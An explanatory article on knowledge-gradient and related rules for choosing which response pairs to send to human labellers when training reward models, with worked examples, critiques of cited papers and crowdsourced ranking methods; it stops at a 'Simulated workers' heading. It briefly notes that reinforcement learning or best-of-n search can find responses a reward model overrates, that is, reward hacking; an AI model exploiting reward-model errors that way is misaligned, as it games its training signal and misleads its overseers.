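# Knowledge-gradient selection of response pairs for human preference labelling

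## What does a human comparison of two model outputs teach a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The basic unit of data is a comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Labelling takes time and money, and a team can generate far more pairs of answers than it can pay people to read. It therefore needs a selection rule, a formula that scores unlabelled pairs to determine which ones to send to labellers. One such rule, the knowledge gradient, selects the pair whose label should most improve a later decision.

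### One comparison, from prompt to score

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The model generates a response pair: response A says a few days and explains how to chill the rice quickly, while response B says a month. A labeller reads both and picks A. This label is relative. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need only be better than the other one, and that comparing two wrong answers can still be useful. Some teams let labellers grade how much better one answer is, then reduce the grade to a win or loss for training. Teams also try to draw both responses from the model they are training or a close relative, because models write differently and labels on another model's text carry over less well.

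Engineers then use the label to train a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict human preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes how they usually build one. They take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a component that outputs a single number. Nobody observes a response's true score, so engineers have to infer it from wins and losses in comparisons, which requires an assumption about how scores produce choices.

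The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two scores, through a logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has no meaning on its own.

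The probit model makes the same assumption but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one: P(A preferred to B) = Φ(s_A − s_B), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. A score gap of 1 gives 84% instead of 73% only because the two models use different units of score; a probit gap of about 0.62 gives 73%. After rescaling, the two curves are nearly identical. The probit model is convenient when uncertainty about the scores is also normally distributed, because some averages then have exact formulas.

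Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the labellers' choices a higher probability. The loss for each label is −log P(chosen response preferred). Suppose A's current score is 1 higher than B's. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the training step widens the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the step narrows the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.73. In each case the magnitude equals the probability the model had given to the other choice, so unexpected labels move the scores more than expected ones.

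The step also changes the scores of responses that no labeller has seen. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues write out, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, s = η·φ, where φ is the list of features and η is the list of weights. A label for A over B shifts η in the direction φ_A − φ_B, so any other response that shares A's distinctive features, such as a clear safety warning, also gets a higher score.

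Developers use the reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of high-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the top one, without further training. Both procedures search for high scores, so they also find responses that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the reward model is accurate on held-out comparisons, since the search can reach responses that were rare or absent in the labelled data.

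Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same labels. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. These probability ratios replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

### Why labels differ in worth

Zhao and Jun (2026) write in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that "not all pairs of responses are equally important". We can compare the rice pair with two others. The first is two drafts of an indemnity clause, in a field where the team has almost no labels. Lawyers would mostly agree on which draft is better, but nobody has asked them yet. The second is two competent short poems, one dry and one warm. Readers have compared them many times and split evenly.

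We can state the contrast exactly using the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the unknown scores, or over the reward model's parameters, given the labels seen so far. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each pair's posterior contains only two equally likely score gaps.

| Pair | Gaps still possible | Chance the next labeller picks A | The same chance after one label for A |
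|---|---|---|---|
| Rice answers | 3.5 or 4.5 | 98% | 98% |
| Indemnity clauses | −2 or +2 | 50% | 79% |
| Poems | −0.1 or +0.1 | 50% | 50.1% |

For the clauses, a labeller picks A with probability 88% if the gap is +2 and 12% if it is −2. By Bayes' rule, one label for A therefore raises the probability of the +2 gap from 50% to 88%. The chance that the next labeller also picks A rises from 50% to 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%. A label on the rice pair barely changes the prediction for that pair. Even a label for B, which occurs about 2% of the time, would lower the chance that the next labeller picks A only from 98.0% to 97.6%.

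The predicted probability starts at 50% for both the clauses and the poems, so a selection rule based only on that probability would treat them alike and could use the whole budget on poems. The clauses and poems differ in the spread of the posterior. The clauses have a lot of reducible uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the scores that more labels would remove. The poems have hardly any. Their remaining uncertainty is noise in the judgements themselves, and a thousand more labels would leave the prediction near 50%. Much of the literature calls the reducible kind epistemic uncertainty and the other kind aleatoric. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no amount of training data can improve on a forecast of 50%.

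Separating lack of knowledge from ambiguity takes two measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the first by how much several separately trained networks disagree, and the second by how much several annotators of the same item disagree. However, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that disagreement among networks can fall to zero while real uncertainty remains. It also proves that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect. If the pool of available pairs contains no legal drafting, labelling more of it may never resolve the reward model's uncertainty about the indemnity clauses.

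A wide posterior also doesn't guarantee a useful label, because a label's usefulness depends on what the team will use the scores for. Zhao and Jun describe a pair whose range of plausible gaps is wide but lies entirely above zero, so the winner is known even though the size of the gap is unclear. A team that only wants to predict winners would do better to ask about a pair whose range straddles zero.

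If every pair had a score gap of 1, two labellers would agree on 61% of pairs (0.73² + 0.27²), which is close to how often people agree on difficult material. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two of its authors judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the general helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries. The samples are small, but they suggest that pairs with a near-even split are common enough to use up much of a labelling budget if pairs are chosen carelessly. Agreement rates alone also don't show why labellers disagree, since they may be nearly indifferent or may have strong, opposing preferences.

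### More pairs than anyone can label

With N prompts and n responses to each, the number of possible response pairs is

N · n(n − 1)/2

and the team can afford labels for only T of them. The number grows with the square of n, and generating extra responses is cheap. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated 30 responses to each prompt with 30 different models. That makes 435 possible pairs per prompt, of which they labelled one, using a language model as the judge. For 1,000 prompts the pool would hold 435,000 pairs.

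T depends on who is judging. The best recent figure for experts comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers compared model-written legal work and took a median of 1.92 minutes per judgement. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 for those at large firms, which puts one label at roughly $4 to $32. These values are imputed, since many of the lawyers worked pro bono. A fresh pair would probably take longer, because each lawyer judged all three pairings of the same three documents and so had often read one or both texts already.

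Other tasks take longer. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes (419 seconds) simply to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. In *ProMedical* (2026), physicians spent around half an hour on each medical pair, though that included checking a detailed rubric. They were paid $4 per pair, and few teams could count on hiring physicians for so little.

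Routine labels cost much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and Banerjee and colleagues put a crowdworker's label at about $1.30. Banerjee and colleagues also priced synthetic examples, in which one language model writes the conversation and another judges it, at one to two cents each. At that price a team can often label first and select later. Careful selection matters most where human judgement is indispensable, especially an expert's. A budget of $10,000 buys 2,500 lawyers' labels at $4 each, or 312 at $32. Even 2,500 labels would cover under 0.6% of the pool of 435,000 pairs.

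Labelling every pair would be wasteful anyway, because the pairs carry overlapping information. Under either preference model the gaps add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 3. Thirty responses to a prompt yield 435 pairs but only 29 independent gaps. A label on one pair therefore changes the posterior for many others, and a good selection rule has to account for those changes.

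The spillover works differently than in an ordinary ranking problem, such as a chess league or a ranking of photographs, where a fixed list of items is compared repeatedly and each item builds up its own record. In reward modelling, most responses are compared with few others or none. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) questions why a model designed for matching players in games should suit reward modelling. A response with no comparisons of its own can get a sensible score only through the features it shares with labelled ones, so the quality of those features limits what any label can contribute.

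Timing also constrains the choice of pairs. Teams that buy labels from a vendor usually receive them in batches. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract costs about $500,000, and the data arrives weekly over six weeks. The team has to commit to thousands of pairs before it sees any of their labels.

### Two assumptions behind the arithmetic

The calculations above rest on two assumptions about labellers. One is that labels are independent given the scores. If the true scores were known, the outcome of one comparison would be no help in predicting the outcome of another, and the probability of a whole set of labels would be the product of the separate probabilities:

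P(y₁, …, y_T | s) = P(y₁ | s) × … × P(y_T | s)

where y₁ to y_T are the labels and s stands for all the scores. This is what allows a team to treat ten labels as ten pieces of evidence. A single labeller with a fixed taste for long answers, judging all ten pairs, would break it.

The other assumption is stationarity, which means that the scores and the judging behaviour stay the same throughout data collection. If a pair is shown in the first week and again in the sixth, A is equally likely to win both times, so an old label counts as much as a new one. This assumption would fail if labellers grew tired or received revised instructions.

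## What does the knowledge gradient calculate?

Suppose a team will return to the user whichever of two responses has the higher expected score. The value of information is how much the team expects its choice to improve if it sees a label first.

For the indemnity clauses, the gap is −2 or +2 with equal probability, so without a label the team may as well return A. With a label, it returns whichever draft the lawyer prefers. In 44% of cases B is better and the lawyer picks it, so switching to B gains 2. In 6% of cases A is better but the lawyer picks B, so switching loses 2. The label is therefore worth 0.44 × 2 − 0.06 × 2 = 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.0025 for the poems, because the better poem leads by only 0.1 and the labeller is only slightly more likely to pick it. For the rice answers the value is zero, since the team returns A whatever the labeller says.

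### Looking one observation ahead

The knowledge gradient computes this value for every available observation, as if each were the last one allowed, and picks the observation with the highest value. In symbols, the value of observation x is

KG(x) = E[max_i μ_i after observing x] − max_i μ_i now

where μ_i is the posterior mean of option i. To evaluate it, take each possible result of x, update the posterior as though that result had arrived, and note the highest mean. Then average those highest means, weighting each by the probability of its result, and subtract today's highest mean.

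The rule comes from ranking and selection, the statistical problem of finding the best of several options from noisy numerical measurements of each. Powell and Ryzhov's *Optimal Learning* (2018) works through an example with five options whose estimated means are 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. The option at 28 has the highest knowledge gradient, 0.75, because a low measurement could drop its estimate below another option's. The option at 24 has the next highest, 0.57, compared with 0.40 for the option at 26, because its posterior variance is 25 rather than 9. A measurement is slightly less likely to raise its estimate above 28, but would raise it further above 28 when it does.

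When the options are independent and the readings have normal noise, the calculation reduces to one line:

KG = b · [d(z) + z·Φ(z)], with z = −gap/b

Here b is the standard deviation of the change that one reading would make to the option's mean, gap is the distance between that mean and the best of the others, and d(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The result is above zero for any finite gap because a numerical reading can always be extreme enough to change the leader. A label has only two possible results, so its value is exactly zero if neither would change the leader.

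Shanti Gupta and Klaus Miescke studied this kind of one-step look-ahead in 1996. Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik developed it under its present name in 2008, in *A Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Sequential Information Collection*. Their 2009 sequel, *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs*, dropped the assumption that measuring one option gives no information about the others. For example, if a laptop sells better than expected, a shop should also raise its forecast for a similar laptop.

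Correlation changes the arithmetic less than one might expect. After a measurement of x, the mean of each option i becomes

μ_i + b_i·Z, with b_i = Cov(i, x) / √(Var(x) + noise variance)

where Z is a single standard normal number shared by all the options. Plotted against Z, each option is a straight line, and the best option at any Z is the one whose line is on top. An algorithm finds the points where the top line changes and computes the average height exactly. With independent beliefs a team has to measure every option at least once. With correlated beliefs it can handle far more options than it has measurements, which is the usual position of anyone choosing among response pairs. Powell and Ryzhov also simulated a shortcut that uses correlations to update beliefs but ignores them when choosing what to measure, and it did considerably worse.

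### What the rule guarantees

The knowledge gradient is optimal by construction when one measurement is left. In ranking and selection, it also finds the best option as the number of measurements grows without limit. Many cruder rules do this too, including measuring options at random, but according to Powell and Ryzhov, no other rule that stays the same throughout has both properties. If there are only two options, the knowledge gradient is optimal for any number of measurements.

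Most real budgets allow more than one measurement but not infinitely many, and the rule has not been proved optimal for such budgets when there are more than two options. The rule ignores any benefit that a measurement has only when combined with later ones. The guarantees also assume that the probability model is correct. If the prior or the assumed noise is wrong, the rule optimizes the wrong expectation, even with one measurement left.

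### A comparison as an inequality

A labeller who prefers A to B reveals less than a numerical measurement would. After such a label, the posterior is no longer normally distributed, which made the knowledge gradient awkward to compute for comparisons. Earlier researchers used an approximation. Wu and Gardner (2026) showed in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* that the exact knowledge gradient has a simple formula.

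They study preferential Bayesian optimization, which uses comparisons to search for the option a person likes best. They model the unknown scores with a Gaussian process, in which the scores of any finite set of options are jointly normal and similar options have correlated scores. They use the probit model for the judgements, so A beats B with probability Φ(s_A − s_B).

Now add a standard normal error ε to the score gap and ask how often the sum is positive. The answer is again Φ(s_A − s_B). A label for A is therefore the same event as

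s_A − s_B + ε ≥ 0

A label gives only the sign of this sum, whereas a numerical measurement of the gap would give its value. If the sign is positive, the update removes the part of a normal distribution where the sum is negative. Because the sum includes the error, the gap itself can still be negative, but large negative gaps become very unlikely while small ones remain quite plausible. The resulting posterior is a lopsided distribution called the extended skew normal, whose mean statisticians had already worked out.

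The formula follows in two steps. Let v be the posterior variance of s_A − s_B. The sum then has variance v + 1, and its mean, measured in standard deviations, is

τ = (μ_A − μ_B) / √(v + 1)

Before the label arrives, the chance that A wins is Φ(τ). If A does win, the expected value of the sum rises by √(v + 1) · d(τ)/Φ(τ), which is the standard result for a normal variable known to be positive. Any other score moves in proportion to its covariance with the sum. For a response C, which may be A, B or a third response,

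E[s_C | A wins] = μ_C + (d(τ)/Φ(τ)) · Cov(s_C, s_A − s_B) / √(v + 1)

If B wins, the plus sign becomes a minus and Φ(τ) becomes Φ(−τ). The knowledge gradient of the pair is then

KG(A, B) = Φ(τ) · max_C E[s_C | A wins] + Φ(−τ) · max_C E[s_C | B wins] − max_C μ_C

Every term on the right-hand side can be computed from the model's existing means, variances and covariances. The calculation is easier for comparisons than for numerical readings, because a comparison has only two possible results to average over and so needs no simulation. With numerical readings, the knowledge gradient of a Gaussian process generally has to be approximated.

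The calculation is exact for one step only. Earlier labels have already made the true posterior non-normal, but the formula starts from a normal approximation to it. Wu and Gardner accept this and note that the predicted means will almost never match the means after the model is refitted with the new label.

### Two pairs, worked through

In this example, two responses have independent scores, each with variance 1, and the judgement noise also has variance 1. The gap between the scores then has variance 2, and the gap plus the noise has variance 3. The table compares a close pair, with mean scores of 0.2 and 0, and a lopsided pair, with mean scores of 3 and 0. In each case the team will return A or B.

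| | Means 0.2 and 0 | Means 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A wins | 54.6% | 95.8% |
| Means of A and B if A wins | 0.62 and −0.42 | 3.05 and −0.05 |
| Means of A and B if B wins | −0.30 and 0.50 | 1.77 and 1.23 |
| Expected best mean after the label | 0.57 | 3.00 |
| Best mean now | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Knowledge gradient | 0.37 | 0 |
| Average variance of the gap after the label (2 before) | 1.16 | 1.74 |

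In the close pair, a win for B puts B ahead, so the team would change its choice. In the lopsided pair, a win for B lowers A's mean by more than a point but leaves A ahead. The team therefore returns A after either label, and A's two possible means, weighted by their probabilities, average to its current mean of 3: 0.958 × 3.05 + 0.042 × 1.77 = 3. The knowledge gradient is therefore exactly zero, as it is for every gap above about 1.8 under these variances.

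The label on the lopsided pair still reduces uncertainty, since the variance of the gap falls from 2 to 1.74 on average. An entropy-based rule would count this reduction. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and the rule picks the label expected to remove the most entropy from the scores. The expected reduction equals the uncertainty about the labeller's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the scores were known. It is 0.40 bits for the close pair and 0.11 bits for the lopsided one.

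Both rules select the close pair here, but they can disagree. Suppose the alternative to the lopsided pair is a pair from another prompt, with equal means and a variance of only 0.05 for each score. A label on the equal pair removes about 0.04 bits of entropy, less than a label on the lopsided pair would, so an entropy-based rule selects the lopsided pair. The knowledge gradient selects the equal pair because a label there raises the expected score by 0.038, while a label on the lopsided pair doesn't raise it at all. If each prompt needs one answer and only one label remains, the knowledge gradient's choice is right. The entropy-based rule has the advantage that it can still select a pair when the next label can't change which response is currently chosen.

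### The noiseless shortcut

Before the exact formula existed, researchers used a simpler quantity. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, defined the expected utility of the best option (EUBO) as

EUBO(A, B) = E[max(s_A, s_B)]

The expected utility of the best option (EUBO) is the average score a team would get if a labeller who never errs told it which of the two responses was better. Lin and colleagues proved that without judgement noise, a pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest knowledge gradient. EUBO is much quicker to compute than the knowledge gradient because it skips the search for the best option after each possible label.

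Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extended the idea to questions in which a person picks the best of several options. They showed that when answers are noisy, the chosen question falls short of the one-step optimum by at most a constant. They also proved that, under regularity conditions, the expected shortfall of the final recommendation shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions asked. Expected improvement, a popular alternative, can fail to converge.

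Wu and Gardner describe EUBO as "only a lower bound" of the exact knowledge gradient when labels are noisy. They omit the subtraction of the current best mean, which is the same for every pair, so EUBO should be compared with the expected best mean after the label. For the close pair above, EUBO is 0.67 and the exact expected best mean is 0.57, so EUBO can't be a lower bound as they state.

If A and B are the only candidates, EUBO is never below the exact figure, because choosing after a fallible label can't beat choosing with full knowledge of the scores. If there are other candidates, EUBO can be above or below it. For example, if a third response is certain to score 2, the expected best mean after the label is at least 2, while the EUBO of the original pair stays at 0.67. The remark may be a compressed version of a theorem by Lin and colleagues, which gives a lower bound on the exact value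 of the pair that EUBO selects. The theorem limits how poor EUBO's choice can be, but it doesn't make EUBO itself a bound.

Unlike the knowledge gradient, EUBO treats every label as reliable. For the lopsided pair it gives 3.009, slightly above the current best mean of 3, because an infallible labeller would occasionally reveal that B was better. A real labeller can make mistakes, so a label favouring B wouldn't be strong enough evidence to choose B.

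### Tests on artificial functions

Wu and Gardner tested the exact rule on six mathematical functions of two to seven variables. The task was to find the input with the highest output, using only comparisons from a simulated judge. They compared the knowledge gradient with EUBO, with near-random selection, and with LogEI, a form of expected improvement designed for numerical readings. Each run began with four random comparisons per variable and continued for 100 more, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. They measured performance by the optimality gap, the difference between the function's true maximum and its value at the input the model predicted to be best.

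The simulated judge's noise was set so that it got 10% of comparisons among the top 1% of inputs wrong in one experiment and 30% in the other. At the lower noise level, the knowledge gradient beat every alternative on all but one of the functions. At the higher level, it again beat nearly all the alternatives. LogEI was competitive with both preference-based rules even though it can't represent a comparison, so a good part of the benefit may come from searching near promising inputs by any sensible method. The judge followed the probit model that the knowledge gradient assumes, and no people took part, so the tests can't show how well the rule works with labellers who depart from that model.

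The failure case is a two-dimensional version of the Levy function, which has many small peaks. This time the judge made no errors. Both rules found the right region, but EUBO then chose pairs of inputs very close to the estimated maximum, while the knowledge gradient chose pairs spread on either side of it. After 50 comparisons, EUBO's optimality gap was 0.0182 and the knowledge gradient's was 0.0191.

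The cause of the 5% difference on this one function matters more than its size. The researchers had fixed the noise in the knowledge gradient's look-ahead step at 1, when the true noise was zero. The rule therefore scored comparisons between similar inputs as almost uninformative and avoided them. EUBO assumes noiseless answers, which was correct here. A team using the exact rule has to estimate how noisy its labellers are, and if the estimate is too high, the rule will skip close pairs that the labellers should have compared.

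### When one label is worth nothing and two are not

The zero does little harm for the lopsided pair, because even perfect knowledge of both scores would be worth only 0.009. The problem becomes serious when judgements are noisier. If the score variances stay at 1, the means are 0.7 and 0, and the noise variance rises from 1 to 8, a label for B cuts A's lead from 0.7 to 0.10. That isn't enough to change the choice, so the knowledge gradient is again exactly zero.

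If two labels both favour B, A's lead becomes a deficit of 0.35. This happens 20% of the time, so buying two labels together is worth 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07. Perfect knowledge of the scores would be worth 0.28. The knowledge gradient reflects neither value. It passes over the pair whenever some other label has a positive value, however small, so it never buys the first label that would make a second one useful.

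Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz identified the general phenomenon in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains it geometrically. If a decision-maker has a finite number of actions, each is best over some region of possible beliefs. A belief well inside one region can move a little without changing which action is best, so a small amount of information has no value. Economists say the value of information isn't concave, meaning a further observation can be worth more than the one before it.

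Powell and Ryzhov call the resulting graph an S-curve, flat at first and then steep. In one of their examples, repeated numerical readings have diminishing returns when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but their value follows an S-curve when the standard deviation is 2.5. They write that an S-curve always arises when an observation has only two possible results, as with judging a new player by whether the team won. This claim is too strong if it means that a first label is always nearly worthless, because the close pair above gains 0.37 from one label.

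Their remedy, KG(*), computes the value of n observations of the same option, divides by n, and uses the n that gives the highest average. In the noisy example, one label has zero value, but two have an average value of 0.035 each, so KG(*) may select the pair. The method assumes that the budget can cover all n observations. For smaller budgets, Powell and Ryzhov suggest replacing n with a number that the team tunes in simulation.

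Non-concavity also affects how many options to measure. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) shows that with many identical options, it is often better to ignore some of them completely. In one figure, with 50 measurements and up to 50 options, the best plan under low noise is to measure all 50 options once. At the highest noise level shown, it is better to pick eight options arbitrarily and use all the measurements on those. The paper also proves that the value of information is "eventually concave", so returns diminish once each option has enough measurements.

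### Choosing by the better outcome

The knowledge-gradient rule can get stuck in crowdsourced labelling. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2015) studies workers who give yes-or-no labels to single items, such as whether a photograph shows an adult. An unknown share of workers would say yes to each item, and the aim is to decide correctly, for as many items as possible, whether that share is at least half.

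In this example, there are three items and money for one more label. The first item has two yes labels, the second has one yes and one no, and the third has a single yes. Before any labels, every share of workers who would say yes, from 0 to 1, was equally likely. For the third item, the chance that most workers would say yes is 75%. Another yes, with probability 2/3, would raise it to 87.5%, and a no, with probability 1/3, would lower it to 50%. The expected change is 2/3 × 12.5 − 1/3 × 25 = 0 percentage points, so another label on this item has no value. The value is also zero for the first item, but it is 18.75 points for the second, so the knowledge gradient picks the second.

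With one label left, that is the right choice. But an item's knowledge gradient drops to zero once its tie is broken, even though a single label is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues proved that if the prior weights are whole numbers and the rule picks the first item on the list when several have equal knowledge gradients, it buys one label for each tied item and then labels the first item forever. A larger budget never corrects the mistakes on the other items, so the guarantee of eventually finding the right answer, which holds for numerical readings, fails here. Picking at random among items with equal knowledge gradients lets the rule keep labelling the others, but in many cases it then behaves much like uniform random sampling, and it performed poorly in their experiments.

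Their alternative, introduced in *Optimistic Knowledge Gradient Policy for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowdsourcing* (2013), scores each item by the better of its two possible results instead of their average. The three items then score 6.25, 18.75 and 12.5 points, so none is zero. An item's score shrinks toward zero only as its labels accumulate, so every item keeps getting labels as the budget grows. Chen and colleagues proved that accuracy then approaches 100%. They call this the minimum requirement for a good rule, since it doesn't show how well the rule works on a limited budget. But in simulations and on real data, the optimistic rule also gave more accurate labels than existing methods for the same money. Chen and Lin later worked with Kevin Jiao to extend the knowledge gradient from labelling single items to ranking them.

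With the same change, the optimistic rule would select the noisy pair (means of 0.7 and 0) before the lopsided pair (means of 3 and 0). The better result for the noisy pair is a win for A, which raises the best mean by 0.21, while the better result for the lopsided pair raises it by 0.05. However, the convergence proof covers yes-or-no items and doesn't automatically extend to comparisons with correlated scores.

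Optimism can also lead the rule to choose items on which people are evenly divided. After nine yes and nine no labels, one more label would raise confidence in the majority answer by 8.8 points. The item with two yes labels and no dissent scores 6.25, so the rule chooses the evenly split item first. This happens because the objective gives as much credit for identifying a 51% majority as a 99% one. A rule that measures value in scores, as in the calculation for the poems, gives such near-ties much less weight.

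## How well did it work for crowdsourced ranking?

In crowdsourced ranking, many workers compare pairs from a fixed list of items, and an algorithm combines their answers into one ranking. The knowledge gradient has usually done better than choosing pairs at random, mostly in tests with simulated workers. In the newest comparison, however, a simpler rule that picks the pair whose order is least certain did better than the knowledge gradient at every noise level except the highest.

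Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, developed the version of the knowledge gradient for full rankings. Their method, the approximated knowledge gradient (AKG), uses an approximation because the exact calculation is too slow to repeat before every label.

### From beliefs to a ranking

The 2016 method keeps one joint distribution over all the scores, because a label that moves one item up also changes its position relative to items that nobody compared it with. Chen and Lin could treat each item separately in their earlier work on yes-or-no labels.

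It uses the Bradley-Terry model in its original form, with positive scores θ:

P(i preferred to j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

Setting s = ln θ turns this into the logistic formula for score gaps. Multiplying every θ by the same number doesn't change the probabilities, so the θ values can be scaled to sum to 1. Beliefs about them are expressed as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers with a fixed sum. It has one parameter α_i for each item. The expected value of θ_i is α_i/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters. A larger α₀ means less uncertainty. If every parameter is 1, all possible sets of θ values are equally likely.

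Chen and colleagues measure accuracy with Kendall's tau, scaled as the share of item pairs that the ranking puts in the right order. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5 on average. Since nobody knows the true order, the method maximizes the expected tau, which is the probability that the higher-ranked item in a pair really has the higher score, averaged over all pairs.

Finding the ranking with the highest expected accuracy is usually hard. The pairwise probabilities can conflict, with A probably above B, B probably above C and C probably above A, and no known algorithm resolves such conflicts quickly for every long list. Chen and colleagues proved that, under Dirichlet beliefs, simply sorting the items by their parameters gives the best ranking. If an item with a larger parameter is ranked below one with a smaller parameter, swapping the two always raises the ranking's expected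 accuracy.

Even one comparison makes the true posterior something other than a Dirichlet distribution. The method therefore replaces it after each label with the Dirichlet distribution that has the same expected score for every item and the same expected sum of squared scores. This technique, called moment matching, needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

Take three items with parameters (1, 1, 1), and suppose that item 1 beats item 2. Write c for α₁ + α₂, which is 2 here. The new expected scores are

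- item 1: (α₁ + 1)/α₀ × c/(c + 1) = 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9
- item 2: α₂/α₀ × c/(c + 1) = 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9
- item 3: α₃/α₀ = 1/3, as before

These means fix the ratios of the new parameters but not their total. The total depends on the expected sum of squared scores, which is 0.5 in the true posterior. A Dirichlet distribution with these means and total A has an expected sum of (0.358A + 1)/(A + 1), where 0.358 is the sum of the squared means. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives A = 3.52. Multiplying the means by 3.52 gives new parameters of about (1.57, 0.78, 1.17), so the best ranking is now 1, 3, 2.

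The approximation is good after one label. It gives a 73% chance that item 1 is truly better than item 2, compared with the exact figure of 75%. For item 1 over item 3, both methods give 61%, and for item 3 over item 2, the approximation gives 64% instead of 61%. The expected accuracy of the ranking is 65.9% with both methods, up from 50%.

If a second label then has item 2 beating item 1, each has won once, and the exact expected scores of all three items return to one third. Moment matching instead gives 0.31, 0.35 and 0.33, which puts item 2 first and item 1 last. The final ranking can therefore depend on the order in which the same labels arrive, with the later one counting for more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that errors carry over from step to step and that they have no bound on the total error.

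### Choosing the next pair

To score a pair, AKG carries out this update once for each possible winner. It sorts the items under each set of new parameters, computes the expected accuracy and subtracts the current figure. The score is the average of the two changes, weighted by the chance of each result:

AKG(i, j) = α_i/(α_i + α_j) × R(i wins) + α_j/(α_i + α_j) × R(j wins)

Here R is the change in expected accuracy. The rule sends workers the pair with the highest score.

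The paper prints this formula with α_i/(α_i + α_j) in front of both terms, in both the derivation and the algorithm. The second weight should be α_j/(α_i + α_j), as in the paper's formula for the chance that item j wins. The weights are correct in the version for workers of differing reliability, so this is probably a misprint, but it affects anyone who copies the algorithm. The table continues the example after item 1 has beaten item 2.

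| Next pair | Expected gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Score with the weights as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Items 2 and 3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The correct formula selects items 2 and 3, while the printed one selects items 1 and 3. Before the first label, all three pairs tie with an expected gain of 15.9 points each.

A label can swap the two items in a comparison only if their parameters differ by less than 1. When neither result would change the ranking, the true expected gain is zero. AKG's estimate usually won't be exactly zero, because moment matching preserves the expected scores but not the probability that one item outranks another. Its choice among such pairs then depends on approximation error. This should matter less when ranking a full list than when searching for one winner, since a long list nearly always contains neighbours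 that a single label could swap.

### Choosing the worker as well

Crowd workers differ in care and skill, and some click at random to collect the payment. Chen and colleagues extend the rule to choose a worker along with each pair. Every worker w has a reliability ρ_w between 0 and 1, and

P(w prefers i to j) = ρ_w × θ_i/(θ_i + θ_j) + (1 − ρ_w) × θ_j/(θ_i + θ_j)

A worker with a reliability of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, but can still prefer the lower-scoring item because the two scores may be close. A worker with a reliability of 0.5 gives answers that carry no information, and one with a reliability of 0 reverses every judgement, perhaps after misreading the instructions.

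Each worker's reliability has a beta distribution, which the method updates together with the item scores by moment matching. Suppose a new worker has an expected reliability of 80%, with beta parameters 4 and 1, and compares two items whose parameters are 3 and 1. Choosing the stronger item raises the worker's expected reliability to 82%, and choosing the weaker one lowers it to 76%. If the items have equal parameters, the estimate stays at 80%. A label is evidence about the worker only when earlier labels have already given some idea of the right answer, so the method has to use part of its labelling budget to learn which workers are reliable.

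The labels alone can't determine whether a ranking or its reverse is correct. If every worker's reliability changed from ρ to 1 − ρ and the true ranking were reversed, every answer would have the same probability as before. Only the prior belief that most workers are reliable rules out the reversed ranking. The model also treats workers' mistakes as independent, so it can't detect a bias that most of the crowd shares.

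### Simulated workers

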